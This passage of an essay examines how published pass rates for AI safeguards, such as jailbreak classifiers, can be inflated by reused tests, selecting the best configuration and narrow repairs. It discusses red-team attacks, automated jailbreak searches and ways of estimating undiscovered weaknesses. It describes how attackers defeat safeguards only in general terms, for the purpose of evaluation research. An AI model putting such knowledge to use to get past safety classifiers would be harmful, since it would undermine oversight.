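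Internal teams and outside partners tried new attacks on the release candidate. Together with the bug bounty, they found several methods that worked, though most of the answers were much worse than an unprotected model's. Anthropic writes that it has identified effective remedies, but it gives no success rate for the attacks and doesn't explain in the main text how it established that the remedies work. It may have tested them on the same attacks, on new ones or on both.

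The fourth premise is therefore true of the table's percentages for the release candidate, at least in the sense that they come from old attacks, but not of the hours of effort, which measure an earlier system fairly cleanly. xAI's outside testers also received an early version of Grok 4.20, so their findings may not describe the model that shipped.

### An audit of nine disclosures

A review that Kaur published in July 2026 gives some support to the claim that readers cannot compute the overstatement. Kaur searched nine public documents about models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta for rates of harmful behaviour. Only one result came with exact numbers of both failures and trials, presumably the 4 harmful cases in 328 held-out prompts for Claude 2. None of the documents reported how strongly results on related prompts depended on one another.

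Kaur calls the review preliminary. The nine documents date from 2023 to May 2025, so they can't show what developers disclosed in 2026. Practice may be improving, at least among outside testers. For example, SecureBio's full technical report on GPT-6.2 Astra includes a review against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments. Kaur also points out that laboratories already have the missing figures when they run an evaluation, so the audit shows only that they didn't report them.

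Even complete counts would not be enough, because they give a valid interval only for one configuration tested once. Kaur proposes a template for developers with 22 entries, including the unit of each trial, the correlation between prompts and the gap between known and new attacks, but none for the number of configurations tried. A developer could complete the whole template for the best of 40 configurations without disclosing the other 39.

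### Objection: repairs often generalize

Many changes made in response to a test make a safeguard better against attacks that nobody has tested, even though such changes are suspect under the argument. The rapid-response trial is good evidence of this. Anthropic divided about 16,000 prompts from an earlier red-teaming exercise into an older and a newer half. It had language models write variations on the older attacks, trained a classifier on them and tested it on the newer half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. By the formula for patched failures, f × (1 − g), about 95% of the benefit carried over.

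People who raise this objection accept that results guide development and that developers publish scores from related tests. They reject the third premise because a twentyfold improvement is far larger than the likely random error in a test of about 8,000 prompts.

This reassurance is limited because the red-teamers who wrote the later attacks were not facing the retrained classifier, and some were probably still refining ideas from the older half. People who attack a released safeguard can look for whatever the latest repair missed. Anthropic expects some new methods to get past this kind of defence entirely. The retrained classifier also blocked more harmless material, with false positives rising from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of biology questions.

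A better experiment would have skilled attackers spend equal time on the old and retrained classifiers without knowing which was which. If their success rate fell by close to a factor of 20 on the retrained classifier, the objection would be largely right. If they needed only a few more hours to break it, the 0.53% would mostly reflect outdated attacks.

### Objection: the tests keep changing

Red teams invent new attacks against the current version of the safeguard rather than rerunning the same 520 prompts. This contradicts the first premise, because a developer that faces new attacks in every round isn't reusing a test.

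Automation has made a steady supply of new attacks more realistic. According to a summary by the security company NeuralTrust, OpenAI reported more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a system meant to find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of people in the company's bug bounty combined. Anthropic compared the two on its biological-weapons classifiers, using bounties run between April and September 2026, and announced in October that, by its own assessment, it had met the goal.

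New attacks make a published pass rate more trustworthy only if the rate is measured on those attacks. Developers also need fixed tests, because a comparison with last year's model means little if the attacks have changed. OpenAI's card for Astra has a section on static jailbreak evaluations for this purpose. After the last round of attacks, the developer fixes the weaknesses the attackers found and ships a configuration that has not been tested against new attacks. An automated attacker may also keep using the same families of attack, which would make its successive searches closely related tests.

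To settle this, the developer would have to count the new successful attacks per hour in each round before making repairs. Suppose four different teams put in equal effort, one after the other, and find 16, 9, 4 and 1 new attacks that succeed. The safeguard has then almost certainly become harder to break. But if the same automated search finds 16, 9, 4 and 1, and a newcomer then finds 12, the safeguard has mostly become harder for that search to break.

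### Objection: separate teams see different things

An outside team may notice what the builders overlooked, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone who raises this objection can accept the first two premises but denies that the tests have large blind spots. Developers are investing in outside testing. Anthropic has US and UK government testers examine its systems continually, partly for their national security expertise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, access similar to an employee's.

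Teams from different employers may still miss the same weaknesses, however, if they have read the same jailbreak papers. A developer could measure how much two teams' findings overlap by having them attack the same frozen configuration without talking to each other. Suppose one finds 20 weaknesses and the other 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 20. If it also found half of all the weaknesses, the total is 15 / 0.5 = 30. The two teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain.

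The calculation assumes that a weakness found by one team is no easier than average for the other to find. If both teams favour the same methods, their lists will overlap more and the estimate of how many weaknesses remain unfound will be too low. A third team with a different background, or attacks from real traffic, would provide a check on the estimate.

Finding problems early can also conflict with measuring the result. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need to work inside a company during development. Until recently, they often received only the final checkpoint, the saved version of the model intended for release, shortly before it went public. Apollo is mostly concerned with dangerous behaviour by the models themselves, some of which could occur inside the company long before release. For safeguards, embedded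 testers could also see how many configurations a developer tried and what it learned from each test. But once the developer repairs what they find, their attacks become part of the development test. A late test by people who had no part in development is a better way to get an unbiased score, though a poor way to find problems in time.

### Objection: a margin absorbs the bias

A developer can accept all four premises and still reply that the overstatement doesn't matter, because it demands a better score than it needs. Suppose the developer can tolerate a failure rate of 5% but ships only if it sees at most 4 failures in 200 prompts, or 2%. A safeguard that truly fails on 8% of attempts would pass only about 0.03% of the time, and even 40 independent tries at that level would have only about a 1% chance of producing a pass. The score of a configuration that passes may still overstate its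 robustness, but a seriously inadequate configuration is unlikely to pass by luck.

This protects against chance but not against narrow repairs such as the word-for-word filter, which would pass at any mark. A margin is also hard to show when failures must be very rare. If the tolerable rate is 0.1%, a perfect score on 520 prompts still leaves an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, so the developer can't show any margin.

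A margin in the safeguard itself is different from a margin in the score. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some harmless requests, and some low-risk requests with both good and bad uses, so that they are more likely to catch dangerous ones. It made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A larger margin should help against attacks that the classifier rates as almost harmless, but we can infer little from its size about how much tuning has inflated the pass rate.

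Judging whether a margin in the score is large enough requires the developer's record on earlier products. If, across ten releases, the failure rate on new tests had never exceeded the rate measured during development by more than 1 point, a 3-point margin would look ample. Without such a record, the developer is guessing how much bias the margin must allow for.

### What a developer would have to publish

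ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry, recommends giving readers enough information to understand and trust evaluation results. To let them estimate the discount on a safeguard's pass rate, a developer would need to publish at least these figures:

| Figure | What a reader could do with it |
|---|---|
| Configurations scored on each test, including abandoned ones, and how often their results agreed | Estimate how much choosing the best score inflated it |
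| Feedback after each test (pass or fail, scores or full transcripts) and who saw it | Check whether a statistical guarantee still applies |
| Attacks in the final test that share authors, templates, attack generators or AI judges with the development tests | Judge whether the final test could reveal failures that development had missed |
| The shipped configuration's score on first contact with new tests, before any repairs | Compare it with the development score |
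| Number of failures, prompts and groups of similar prompts behind each rate | Calculate the margin of error |

Anthropic says it can't publish everything about its safety work because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Those are good reasons to keep successful jailbreaks private, but they apply much less to the fact that a team tried 40 configurations and read the transcripts of 39. Evaluators with access to internal records could confirm such numbers without releasing anything else. METR already plans to publish the results of its risk assessments.

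A safeguard's score the first time it faces a test is the most useful single figure, and outsiders sometimes provide one. SecureBio published both the 2.1% from before the repair and the 100% from after it. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a model safety index that combines four public evaluations with a new adversarial test. The company keeps the launch results on a separate page from the live leaderboard, so readers can still see how models did before their developers could respond to the new test. But that test uses common attack techniques, which developers may already have trained against, and the other four evaluations were public before the launch.

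Selection can inflate first-contact scores too, if developers publish only the good ones. Kaur recommends that developers register their harm categories, sampling plan and decision criteria in advance. They would also have to promise to publish the result, good or bad.

The new test may be harder or easier than the old one. To allow for this, a developer could run both tests on an older configuration that it built before either test existed. Suppose the shipped configuration fails on 8 of 2,000 development prompts (0.4%) and 30 of 2,000 new ones (1.5%), while the older configuration fails on 10% of the development prompts and 12% of the new ones. The new test then seems to be about 1.2 times as hard, which would account for a rise from 0.4% to about 0.5%. The remaining percentage point is a rough estimate of the failure rate that selection and patching had hidden. With 30 failures, the 95%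 interval for the new rate runs from about 1.0% to 2.1%, so the hidden part could be as small as 0.5 points or as large as 1.7. The adjustment also assumes that the new test is harder by the same proportion for both configurations, which a second old configuration would help to check.
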